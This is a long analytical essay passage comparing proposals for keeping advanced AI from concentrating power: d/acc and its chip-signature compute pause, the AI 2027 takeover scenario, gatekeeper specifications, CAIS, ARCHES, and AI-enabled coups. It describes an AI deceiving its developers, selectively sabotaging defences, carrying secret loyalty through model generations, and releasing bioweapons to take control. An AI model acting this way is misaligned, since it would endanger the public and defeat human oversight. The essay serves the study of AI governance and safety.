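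Buterin also draws on his experience with Ethereum, whose developers try to prevent any one program or company from dominating the network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He fears that once AIs are stronger than humans, nobody will be able to restore a lost balance. Nielsen agrees, because markets for information often have one or a few winners. Even a stable balance would leave humans as something like pets, which Buterin thinks is hard to avoid in any world run by friendly superintelligences.

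### From tools to close coupling

Buterin's preferred path begins with AI tools that people guide at every step. Many image generators produce a finished picture from one instruction, but he would rather have something closer to a photo editor, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving the picture. He mentions the open agency architecture as a step in a similar direction, because it lets people give feedback between the stages of an AI's work.

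Buterin argues that tools alone would not be enough, because somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person with a keyboard. He wants people and machines to be connected more closely over time, first through eye tracking and similar devices, then through brain-computer interfaces, which could shorten an exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include improving the brain biologically or copying a mind onto a computer, and the resulting superintelligence would combine people and machines.

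This gives engineers something to build, which Buterin considers an advantage over asking them to stop. It also keeps people involved in planning, so an AI has fewer chances to pursue something nobody wanted. The dangers include companies reading people's thoughts, so he would like open-source developers to lead the work. That does not reassure Nielsen, who can in principle rewrite his open-source browser but says that in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given". He expects people to become more dependent on toolmakers as technology becomes part of them.

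The plan also faces the competitive pressure that Gwern described. Buterin himself says that civilisations where humans take a back seat would outperform those where they insist on control. The merged system would be competitive only if the human part added enough to make up for the delay it caused, or if some rule restrained AIs with no human part. Nielsen thinks Buterin's argument needs more work, since chess computers far surpass people and show no sign of taking over the world championship. But chess players forbid computers in their tournaments, and companies and armies may have no such rule.

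Buterin's view had not changed much by 2026. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that in February he criticised a developer's autonomous agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. In a May interview, he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom to act (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*).

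### If there are only a few years

Filtering the world's air and connecting brains to computers could take decades. The criticism of Buterin's first essay that he found most compelling was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, accelerating good technology would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous kind. In the 80,000 Hours interview he had answered that he gives some weight to timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, so it makes sense to do some work for each. He added that people who want more time must know what they would use it for. This supports continued work on defence but leaves open how to get that time.

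In his 2025 essay, Buterin therefore considers which regulation he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He is wary of rules that fit today's technology too closely. California's bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million, far below that threshold. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

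Buterin prefers to start with liability, which lets people who suffer damage sue those responsible. The law could place liability on an AI's users, the companies that offer it as a service, or its developers. He thinks user liability gives the best incentives because users decide what the AI does, and it would encourage them to choose AI that follows their intentions closely. But a user may be anonymous or have little money, so he would also place some liability on companies that have both more control and more resources.

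He adds a less familiar group, the owners and operators of equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. If a rogue AI broke into a laboratory's DNA synthesiser and made a dangerous virus, the laboratory would have to pay for part of the harm. This would give every laboratory, data centre and power company a reason to secure its machines before an attack by any AI, though it seems harsh to make a victim pay.

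Liability gives the weakest incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because nobody can pay more than they own. A laboratory worth $50 million might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5,000 a year, so they would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap, but if civilisation ended, no insurer could pay and no court could enforce a claim. Liability is better suited to encouraging the ordinary security that a defence against catastrophe would depend on.

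### A pause built into the chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, manufacturers would build a trusted component into every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any of the three could stop the chips by withholding its signature, so the choice of bodies would matter a great deal.

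The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could authorise one company's machines without authorising all the others. This would make it hard to exempt an army or a favoured firm. Until an emergency, the scheme would be little burden to developers. Buterin would exclude laptops and other consumer devices, and he thinks the nuisance of having to go online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to them.

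If the computing used to train the leading AI models grows fivefold each year, cutting it to one-tenth undoes log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years of growth, and cutting it to one-hundredth undoes about 2.9 years. Better algorithms reduce the effect, because they let developers do more with the same chips. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective computing would grow fifteenfold, and the two cuts would undo only about 0.85 and 1.7 years. Algorithms would also keep improving during the pause.

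The lock also has to be in the chips before anyone needs it. If the world's stock of AI chips grew fivefold a year and every new chip contained the lock, older chips would still provide a tenth of all computing power after 1.4 years and a hundredth after 2.9. Their share would take longer to fall if the stock grew more slowly. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have to agree on the scheme almost at once, long before most of them saw an emergency.

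Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. The pause would only buy time, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. He wants people to spend that time building defences, and argues that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

### The dispute over "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, provided a detailed test of the idea. In its worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Its AI makes a deal with a rival Chinese AI, and the resulting system, Consensus-1, takes control of the economy. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest.

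Buterin replied that July. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the reply with comments on many of its points. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that a world with such medicine could protect itself from germs much better than ours can.

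He estimated roughly what several defences could achieve together. Better air might cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these cut transmission by a factor of 18. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then reach only 0.83 on average and die out. But this requires all three defences. Without the warnings, for example, each patient would infect 2.5 people and the disease would keep spreading. The warnings are also the hardest part in this scenario, because tests would have to detect an unknown virus that caused no symptoms.

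Buterin expected AI to eventually favour defenders in computer security, since programmers could use it to find their mistakes before releasing code. He supported this with a falling trend in software errors, but he took the trend from a survey written by an AI research tool, so it deserves some caution. He also wanted people to have a personal AI that ran on their own device and acted in their interests, to help them resist persuasion by other AIs. It might be less clever than the AI trying to persuade them, but they would still be better off than without help. He thought that in a short crisis it might be enough for politicians, officials and a few company employees to have such an AI.

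He claimed only that a powerful AI might decide not to attack if there was a good chance that the attack would partly fail. This would hold only if the leading AI did not control all the local police and military systems, could not hack them all at once, and could not persuade everyone that defence was unnecessary.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would be messier than a clean massacre, that longer timelines would help defenders, and that building one dominant AI was not the only option. His main objection was about who would build the defences. In the scenario, all the most capable AIs belong to companies that have failed to align them. Universities or small firms might later build loyal personal AIs, but by then the leading AI could have undermined those projects or driven them out of business.

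Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argued in the comments that if the best AIs all worked together, they could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor ones. He also doubted the value of defending against particular attacks, since a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people had prepared for. Failed defences would be especially serious because there may be no second try. Communities improved their defences against disease and hackers by surviving earlier attacks and learning from them. Buterin's 2023 essay warns that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a nuclear war, might leave no survivors.

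Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested that OpenBrain's employees could catch sabotage by asking their AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out a good idea that the experts had found, this would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that such evidence would persuade enough people, because the AI could pursue many impressive projects and neglect only those that threatened its plans. He thought employees would disagree about whether an omission was suspicious, much as the public now disagrees about how AI companies behave.

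The two also disagreed about speed. Kokotajlo thought defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months in the race. Davidson replied that new equipment takes years to install after it is invented, so six months might not matter. If he is right, defenders could use the time the attacker needs to build factories and drones, though a purely digital attack could happen without that delay.

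Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, asked why anyone should expect defenders to keep up. Some people had already developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, yet nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. His example shows that companies won't always build a defence in time just because the technology exists, though it doesn't show that such a defence is impossible. Nielsen had made a related point in 2023, that markets supply too little safety and d/acc does not explain how to change this.

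Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is also in tension with his earlier view. He writes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so d/acc needs several groups with AI of similar strength. In 2023 he had called that kind of balance unstable. The pause could slow a leader down, but only if governments had installed it and used it in time. He therefore supports wide access to AI and opposes racing to beat China, though he does not think speeding up the most advanced AI is good merely because the result is open source.

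The argument continued after Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce as a proposal, not a prediction. In a post that the investment platform Moomoo copied to its site, Buterin remarked that the plan and its critics seem locked into incompatible views of how fast AI will advance and how much it will matter. The dispute over d/acc is much the same, since the programme seems sensible to people who expect decades of gradual progress but would finish too late for those who expect a sudden leap.

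### When a defence helps an attacker

Even with plenty of time, somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive. Nielsen thinks most technology can be used for both attack and defence, and notes that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. A vaccine is not a weapon, even though withholding it from an enemy can kill people. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear. He compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about its limits.

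Even a clearly defensive technology, such as air filters, can make an attack more tempting if only one side has it. A country that filters the air in every building has less to fear from a virus that it releases itself. This is a reason to spread defences widely, and it means that the order in which countries install them can matter as much as the technology.

Software is harder to classify because an AI that finds bugs helps both programmers who run it before release and attackers who run it afterwards. Buterin acknowledges that an attacker with exclusive access to a very good bug-finder would, for a time, discover many weaknesses. He proposes making such tools available to defenders too, but old systems that nobody updates would remain exposed to anyone with a bug-finder.

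In his comments, Kokotajlo disagrees with Buterin about what to do when protection is too expensive or comes too late. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could gain control of a system for hunting wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is practical, but societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks the same applies to superintelligence, so the most powerful AIs at any time must be trustworthy.

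Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and are easy to make once somebody knows how. Humanity has often responded to threats with new rules and inventions, as with the Montreal Protocol, but this requires time and a small enough number of people to regulate. If a recipe for ruin exists, Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection may be never to discover it. Some of the research Buterin wants to accelerate, such as work on viruses, could bring someone closer to finding one.

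## What stops one system or owner from taking control

All four proposals face a dilemma if some technologies are too dangerous for anyone to discover. Safety would then require an enforcer that can stop anyone from looking for them, and an enforcer with that power over everyone is a sovereign. In that case, a safe order without a sovereign is impossible, and people can only hope that the sovereign is good.

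### Enforcement without a ruler

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The easier one to reject is that every such enforcer is a sovereign, with open-ended authority and nobody to overrule it. An enforcer might be limited to preventing a short list of things, or might need several parties to agree before it could act.

An enforcer with a short list of instructions may still be able to do much more than the list allows. To stop a nuclear-armed state from building a forbidden AI, it would need enough force or influence to win a confrontation with that state, and it could use the same strength for other purposes. A short list is a better safeguard if the enforcer's tools are as limited as its instructions. A water company, for example, can cut off a house's supply but cannot arrest the people inside. It could still demand almost anything from a city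 by threatening to cut off the water. Limited tools are therefore safe only if people can manage for a while without whatever the enforcer controls.

If several parties share enforcement, each can restrain the others. They would still be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition if they always acted as a single agent, but a council whose members can refuse to cooperate is easier to restrain than a single machine. The arrangement fails if the members all come to want the same thing at everyone else's expense, or if one member can choose the others' successors.

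One can also argue that a safe order doesn't need an enforcer with such reach. If defence is good enough, most attacks fail and few people attempt them. But Drexler's version of this idea includes a great deal of policing. In *Reframing superintelligence* he imagines a world prepared for hostile superintelligent agents, where advanced AI provides impartial, purely defensive security services that keep people physically safe whatever those agents want. These services would watch untrustworthy actors closely enough to cap the physical harm they could do, and would block threats in advance. Crude measures might severely restrict the resources people could have, while better ones could be milder.

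Somebody would have to run these services and decide who was untrustworthy. Drexler acknowledges that this raises questions about physical enforcement, constitutions and how different legal systems could coexist, but does not try to answer them. He clearly rejects the idea of a single AI agent taking over the world and optimising the future for human values. He thinks people would never agree on a definition of those values or trust the system, and that powerful opponents would probably act before it could take control.

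The dilemma therefore does not prove that a sovereign is unavoidable, but it shows what to ask of each proposal: who can overrule an AI system, and who can change the rules for doing so.

| Proposal | Who or what can overrule an AI system | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open agency architecture (2022) | The gatekeeper before the system acts, and a monitor and backup afterwards | The stakeholders who agree on the specification |
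| Safeguarded AI (2024) | The same, but separately for each application | The stakeholders in that application |
| Comprehensive AI services | The client, who can reject a plan or stop the work | The client and the developers |
| ARCHES | Ideally, each member of a diverse committee | Left to future research |
| d/acc | The user and, in an emergency, any of three international bodies | Whoever appoints those bodies and controls the making of chips |

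### A guardian for a limited time

A footnote in Dalrymple's 2022 draft is hard to reconcile with a world without a ruler. The AI is supposed to keep the features that measure violations near zero. According to the footnote, for a fixed period after deployment, while the AI is building planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count towards its score.

This exception makes sense at the start, because the agent could not yet prevent wars and murders, and no policy could pass if those counted against it. But the exception also implies that violations by other people would count once the period was over, so the system, or the infrastructure it had built, would have to prevent them. In the discussion under the draft, Dalrymple describes the goal as a transformative AI that defends against AGI, which is close to what the advocates of a guardian want.

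Dalrymple meant his guardian only as a stopgap, though, with much narrower aims than theirs. It could act only within limits that humans had written down and somebody had proved it would respect. While those limits held, it would have great power over only a short list of matters, so it would not be a full sovereign.

The list of outcomes in the specification may be hard to keep short. Besides ruling out the worst outcomes, Dalrymple wanted the specification to guarantee some good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. This condition is humane, but meeting it could require the system to influence prices, wages and property worldwide. A time limit on the agent also does not settle who controls the infrastructure afterwards. A government or company that took over equipment able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI would gain great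 power.

Dalrymple's later programme instead provides a separate gatekeeper for each application, so a grid operator can reject a policy without consulting the people who run hospitals, and a bad specification for one grid does not affect other grids. This avoids the charge of building a guardian, but it also gives up the job the guardian was meant to do, because none of these gatekeepers could stop a laboratory that used no gatekeeper at all. An international consensus was supposed to prevent that, but Dalrymple, who directs the programme, now thinks such a consensus is less likely.

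If separate gatekeepers all use the same proof checker, anyone who hid a flaw in it could weaken them all. A checker of a few hundred lines is at least small enough for many people to inspect, unlike the AI models whose work it checks.

### Who holds the pause keys

The three international bodies in Buterin's emergency scheme would have far less power than Dalrymple's agent. They could only give or withhold the weekly signatures for all industrial AI chips at once, and could not direct how anyone used the chips. In *d/acc* Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record very hard to alter.

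Once hospitals, banks and armies depended on these chips, any one of the three bodies could still threaten everyone by threatening to withhold its signature, since one missing signature is enough to stop the chips. If each body had a 10% chance of being under improper control at some point in a decade, independently of the others, there would be about a 27% chance that this happened to at least one of them, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it happened to all three. The scheme is therefore very good at preventing a captured body from keeping the chips running against the others' wishes, but much worse at preventing one from stopping them without good reason.

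If only two of the three signatures were required, no single body could blackmail the world by withholding its own. But a single honest body also could not stop the chips in a real emergency if the other two had been bribed or deceived. Buterin's choice to require all three makes sense if he fears a runaway AI more than an unnecessary shutdown.

Buterin does not say who would appoint the bodies' leaders or replace a body that abused its power. Inspectors could make random checks that chips contained the lock. A country that made its own chips and refused inspection would be outside the scheme, and somebody would have to decide how to respond.

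Buterin contrasts his approach with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its computing hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation, and he would rather limit everyone equally. Both plans could use the same technology, but in Aschenbrenner's, one state would control it and could keep its own machines running, which comes close to making that state a singleton.

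### How many hands hold AI today

All of this matters less if power over AI is already widely spread and likely to stay that way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports that by April 2025, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. The lead had changed hands, so being first had not allowed any company to shut the others out, but it had passed among only three companies. A ranking on one test is also weak evidence of who owns the computers.

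Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall. It cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so the industry has many features of a natural monopoly. Governments might also merge projects to keep the technology away from terrorists and rival states. A project with a large lead could then extend it by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

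Automated research might widen the gap further. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If automation sped up progress tenfold, a company that kept a model to itself for six months would make as much progress in that time as it now makes in five years.

Power can also become concentrated within each AI company, however many companies there are. Many employees of AI companies can use powerful models that have few safety restrictions. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as the models become more dangerous, but chief executives and senior officials may be able to insist on keeping theirs. If AI systems also replaced the researchers, only a handful of people might know what the best models could do. A world with five equally strong companies would be multipolar, but if each company obeyed one person, five people would be in a position to attempt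 a coup.

### Coups without soldiers

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, including in established democracies. If each AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a company might be able to run millions or billions of them by 2030. The AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might openly obey one leader or be secretly loyal to somebody. A few people might also keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

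Secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would do the same to its successor, and eventually an army might buy robots that ran on a later model. Testing the robots before purchase might be too late, because the company's AI systems would already be helping them pass. The company might also be the only organisation with enough expertise to examine the robots.

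An army could also make the simpler mistake of deploying robots that put the head of state's orders above the law. Plotters might hack an army's robots, or use AI to design and build a new force in secret, with no human workers to warn anyone. They might not need a large force, since Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other troops from intervening.

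Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. Suppose each provider has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, so an army with a single provider has a 5% chance of being wholly compromised. With five providers, each supplying a fifth of the army's robots, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is compromised, but only about a 0.12% chance that three or more are. Five providers are much safer than one if a coup needs most of the robots, but more dangerous if a fifth is enough. The loyal robots must therefore be able to resist the others and have orders to do so.

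If the specification forbade attacks on the government, the gatekeeper could reject a secretly loyal policy that planned one, because the policy would have no valid proof that it met the specification. Drexler's independent reviewers would help only if their models had different origins, since a loyalty hidden in a model they all derived from could affect every reviewer.

These arguments concern future AI systems and are supported by invented scenarios. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought says the deception in current models is basic and easy to detect. Forethought also points out that a coup could happen whether or not developers solve the alignment problem. An obedient AI could give its owner control of the state, and a deceptive one might help its owner take power and then seize it for itself.

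### A laboratory far ahead

Suppose one laboratory automates its research before anyone else and is soon two years ahead.

Comprehensive AI services would not prevent one owner from taking control. *Reframing superintelligence* acknowledges that if private tools speed up research enough, one competitor could get far ahead of the others and hold the strongest capabilities. Dividing the work among many services makes no difference if the leader owns them all. But Drexler argues that even an enormous capability does not automatically bring control. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. A superb hacking system has that advantage only if everyone else's computers are still easy to break into.

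Drexler also mentions dividing complementary capabilities among organisations, so that each depends on the others and can see what they are doing. For example, one might design the chips and another train the models. The organisations would have to arrange this before any of them had a large lead, because the leader would have little reason to agree afterwards.

The gatekeeper does not constrain a laboratory that refuses to use it. A laboratory that adopted the 2022 plan would deploy the planetary agent itself, and everyone else's protection would depend on whether they had helped write the specification.

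Buterin's pause would stop the leader along with everyone else. He argues in *d/acc* that cutting available computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast fight with the humans trying to stop it. The pause is less useful against a human owner, because the leading laboratory would keep its models and methods. It would still be ahead when the chips started again, unless others had used the time to catch up or build defences.

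In ARCHES, the unsafe development race is the problem that leads to one system or owner taking control. Critch and Krueger warn that a military or terrorist group in such a race might even deploy a deadly system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors. They propose that rivals share control of one system. But their nine types of risk all concern human extinction, so none covers a laboratory that takes over the world and keeps everyone alive.

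### A company that owns most of the services

Now suppose that many AI services exist, but one company owns most of them, including those that audit the others.

An owner who seeks control is the hardest case for Drexler's proposals. Bounded tasks and opposed reviewers help a client control AI systems but don't give the public any control over the client, and an owner who dislikes an auditor's reports can replace the auditor. Drexler recognises this limit in the preface to *Reframing superintelligence*, where he suggests that problems with what advanced AI might choose to do are relatively tractable, which draws attention to what people might choose to do with it. Protection would have to come from competition law, or from customers who insisted on buying from several suppliers.

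Gatekeepers would probably find nothing wrong if one company ran every power grid in the world. The specification for a grid limits the risk of blackouts, and the company could meet it on each one. Stakeholders could add a limit on market share, but the people who write the specification for one grid would not usually be responsible for the others.

The closest risk in ARCHES is the economic displacement of humans, although there the machines end up serving nobody, while here a few people still own them and profit. Critch and Krueger also warn that companies which collaborate to govern AI could gain too much power over other institutions and the public. Such collaboration is their remedy for a race, but it could help create a monopoly. They want any collaboration to respect the letter and spirit of competition law, which they admit makes it harder to design.

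Buterin objects to this kind of monopoly more directly than the others, and favours open-source tools that people can run on their own devices. He concedes in *d/acc* that avoiding central points of control rules out many of the usual ways to make money. The leading vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-ageing medicines are proprietary, and he thinks open alternatives will often need charitable or public funding. These alternatives would have to compete with companies that can spend billions on a single model.

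### A captured safety specification

Finally, suppose a political faction gains control of the body that writes the safety specification.

The gatekeeper plan is the most exposed of the four, because a sound checker would apply a corrupt specification as reliably as a good one. For example, if the specification forbade an AI to help anyone attack the legitimate government, a faction could redefine "legitimate" to mean itself, and every proof would still be valid. This would be hard to do secretly, because the specification is written for people to read and the software records who approved each change. The faction could still do it openly if nobody had the power to object.

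With separate gatekeepers, a faction that captured the specification for one power grid would control only that grid. Under the 2022 plan, a faction that captured the specification could misuse a planetary agent until the agent's time ran out. Separate gatekeepers therefore limit the damage from a captured specification better, but they can do less about a laboratory far ahead of its rivals.

CAIS has no central specification, but a widely used component could accidentally become one. *Reframing superintelligence* proposes training AI on law, news, fiction and other records to predict which actions people would approve of. These predictions could guide other services, including those that advise powerful people. If most services relied on the same model of approval, whoever trained it could change how they all behaved. Clients could reduce this danger by using models from different developers.

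ARCHES treats this as a case of one group risking everyone's safety for its own agenda. Critch and Krueger suggest letting any member of the governing committee start a shutdown, which would help against a faction that had captured some of the seats, but not one that had captured them all. Committees can also fail without bribery or threats, because members adopt each other's opinions or assume someone else is dealing with the problem.

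With d/acc, a faction would have to capture the holders of the pause keys or the people who decide which defences get funded. In cryptocurrency funding, Buterin has seen that votes by many people tended to become popularity contests, and that when a small group of experts decided, applicants who knew them personally had an advantage. His latest proposal, deep funding, gives each juror a small random sample of narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models answer the remaining questions, and the final result relies on the models that best match the jurors' answers. This makes corruption harder because each juror has little influence. If a faction gained control of the funding, it could waste money and leave people without defences they needed, but it would not have an AI proven to obey its rules.

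## What each proposal assumes about attack and defence

The four proposals differ widely in how much they rely on defence keeping up with attack. This matters because checks on power are of little use to people who cannot survive an attack. For instance, a committee with a veto can do nothing about an engineered virus that an outsider has already released.

### How much each proposal needs defence to win

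Buterin's programme depends on defence being able to keep up with attack. In *d/acc* he says the aim is technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge. This standard is demanding because it rules out relying on a benevolent leader to make up for weak defences. If attack stays cheaper than defence in some field no matter how much people invest, d/acc can offer only liability and a temporary pause in that field.

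Dalrymple planned for the opposite case, in which AI makes attack easier than defence. In 2022 he listed this as one route to catastrophe if AI systems also cannot make credible commitments to each other. Partial success in alignment could cause this inability to commit. An AI that always lets its owners correct it cannot credibly promise a rival that it will keep a bargain, because its owners may later order it to break the bargain. Each side may then do best by striking first, and retaliation could escalate until nobody survives.

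His 2022 plan depends on one carefully checked system building protective infrastructure before anyone launches a fatal attack, and does not require defence to be easy for everybody. The revised Safeguarded AI programme, which tries to make society more resilient, relies much more on ordinary defenders being able to resist attacks.

Drexler's argument is based on timing and resources, not on a claim that defence is naturally easier. *Reframing superintelligence* notes that many nominally defensive systems can also attack, and that nuclear deterrence depends on this. He expects superintelligent-level services to exist before any dangerous general agent, so people could use them to prepare without opposition. In simulations, some AI systems would invent attacks and others would design defences against them. The simulations could give the attackers better technology than they were likely to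 have and give the defenders far more resources. People would then build the defences that won by a wide margin.

This preparation may meet opposition. A hostile agent could arrive early, or a state could see its neighbour's defences as a threat and attack before they were finished. The contests would also cover only the attacks that the attacking side thought of.

ARCHES takes no position on whether defence will win. The slower risks it describes would remain even if every attack failed, because defences such as firewalls and air filters don't stop companies from replacing their staff or people from losing skills they have handed to machines.

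### More investment can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the advantage can shift between attacker and defender simply because both invest more, although people often speak as if each technology favoured one or the other. In the paper's example, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall twice as long is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

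The same reasoning applies to mistakes in software. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not is called a zero day. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders independently find and fix *D*. The defenders miss a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all flaws, and on average they miss the same fraction of the ones the attackers found. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

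*A*(*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 100 flaws, and both sides finding the same share, the results are:

| Share that each side finds | Found by attackers | Of those, fixed by defenders | Still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | about 98 | about 1 |

When attackers and defenders both find few flaws, the defenders' work hardly matters, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had argued for this reason that looking for flaws does little to stop attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds at low levels of effort, but once each side finds more than half the flaws, further progress by both reduces the number that attackers can use.

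An AI tool that makes everyone better at finding flaws moves both sides down the table. It helps attackers at first, and helps defenders later if it becomes good enough. Defenders can make the middle period less dangerous by working harder than attackers. If they always find twice the share of flaws that attackers find, the worst case falls from 25 usable flaws to 12.5.

The result could also change if both sides use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say this favours the defender. If both sides found exactly the same 50 flaws, attackers would have none left to exploit, provided the defenders fixed them in time. But programmers also keep introducing new flaws, so the defenders' eventual advantage depends on finding flaws faster than new ones appear.

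An average of one usable flaw is still dangerous if one is enough for a disaster. When each side has a 99% chance of finding each flaw, there is about a 63% chance that at least one remains usable. To reduce that to 1%, each side's chance of finding each flaw would have to rise to about 99.99%.

### Where the pattern fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be almost safe. With enough money, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. With less money, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere and achieve something if it succeeds anywhere.

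Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. Increasing the numbers of missiles and interceptors in proportion therefore helps only the attacker. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. Each missile then has a 9% chance of getting through (0.3 × 0.3). An average of 0.9 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 9 get through in an attack of 100, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors.

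The software model fails when people do not install repairs. In the model, a flaw is closed once the defenders find it, but a machine that never receives updates remains vulnerable to all 99 flaws in the last row of the table. Publishing a repair can put that machine at greater risk, because attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw is.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave biological attacks, and scams such as fraudulent emails, to later research. Defenders have an advantage with disease that they lack with software, because they don't have to close every gap. If each patient would infect five others, the outbreak shrinks if defenders prevent slightly more than 80% of those infections. But an attacker can choose or design a more contagious germ. At 15 infections per patient, defenders have to prevent more than 93%, and they can't update human bodies or ventilation systems overnight.

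Persuasion fits the model worst, because a person's judgement has no finite list of weaknesses that a defender could find and repair. Blocking every manipulative argument would require stopping people from hearing arguments at all, which would do great harm.

Even if strengthening defence eventually makes people safer, it may not do so at every stage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace takes little spending to maintain. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to spend heavily to deter war and any war they fight is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly.

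Buterin's programme could therefore make things worse if it reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one and then stalled. But the model is no reason to worry less about weapons that could kill everyone, because a quick war with them would be the most destructive of all.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom made a more general case against relying on defence in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one more through luck than care, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

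His best-known example is "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort. If people could instead have made one from glass, metal and an electric current, no government could have controlled the ingredients, and a few people in every million might have been willing to use one. Better walls or shelters would have done little to save the world's cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary enough that some would do terrible things. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true,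 but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom considers two main solutions, much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. His paper is the source of the "freedom tag", which Buterin criticises as a danger in itself. Buterin adds in *d/acc* that central control is harmful even in milder forms, such as when biotechnology firms resist public scrutiny. Drexler concedes more to Bostrom, because the security services he proposes would also watch people and act in advance.

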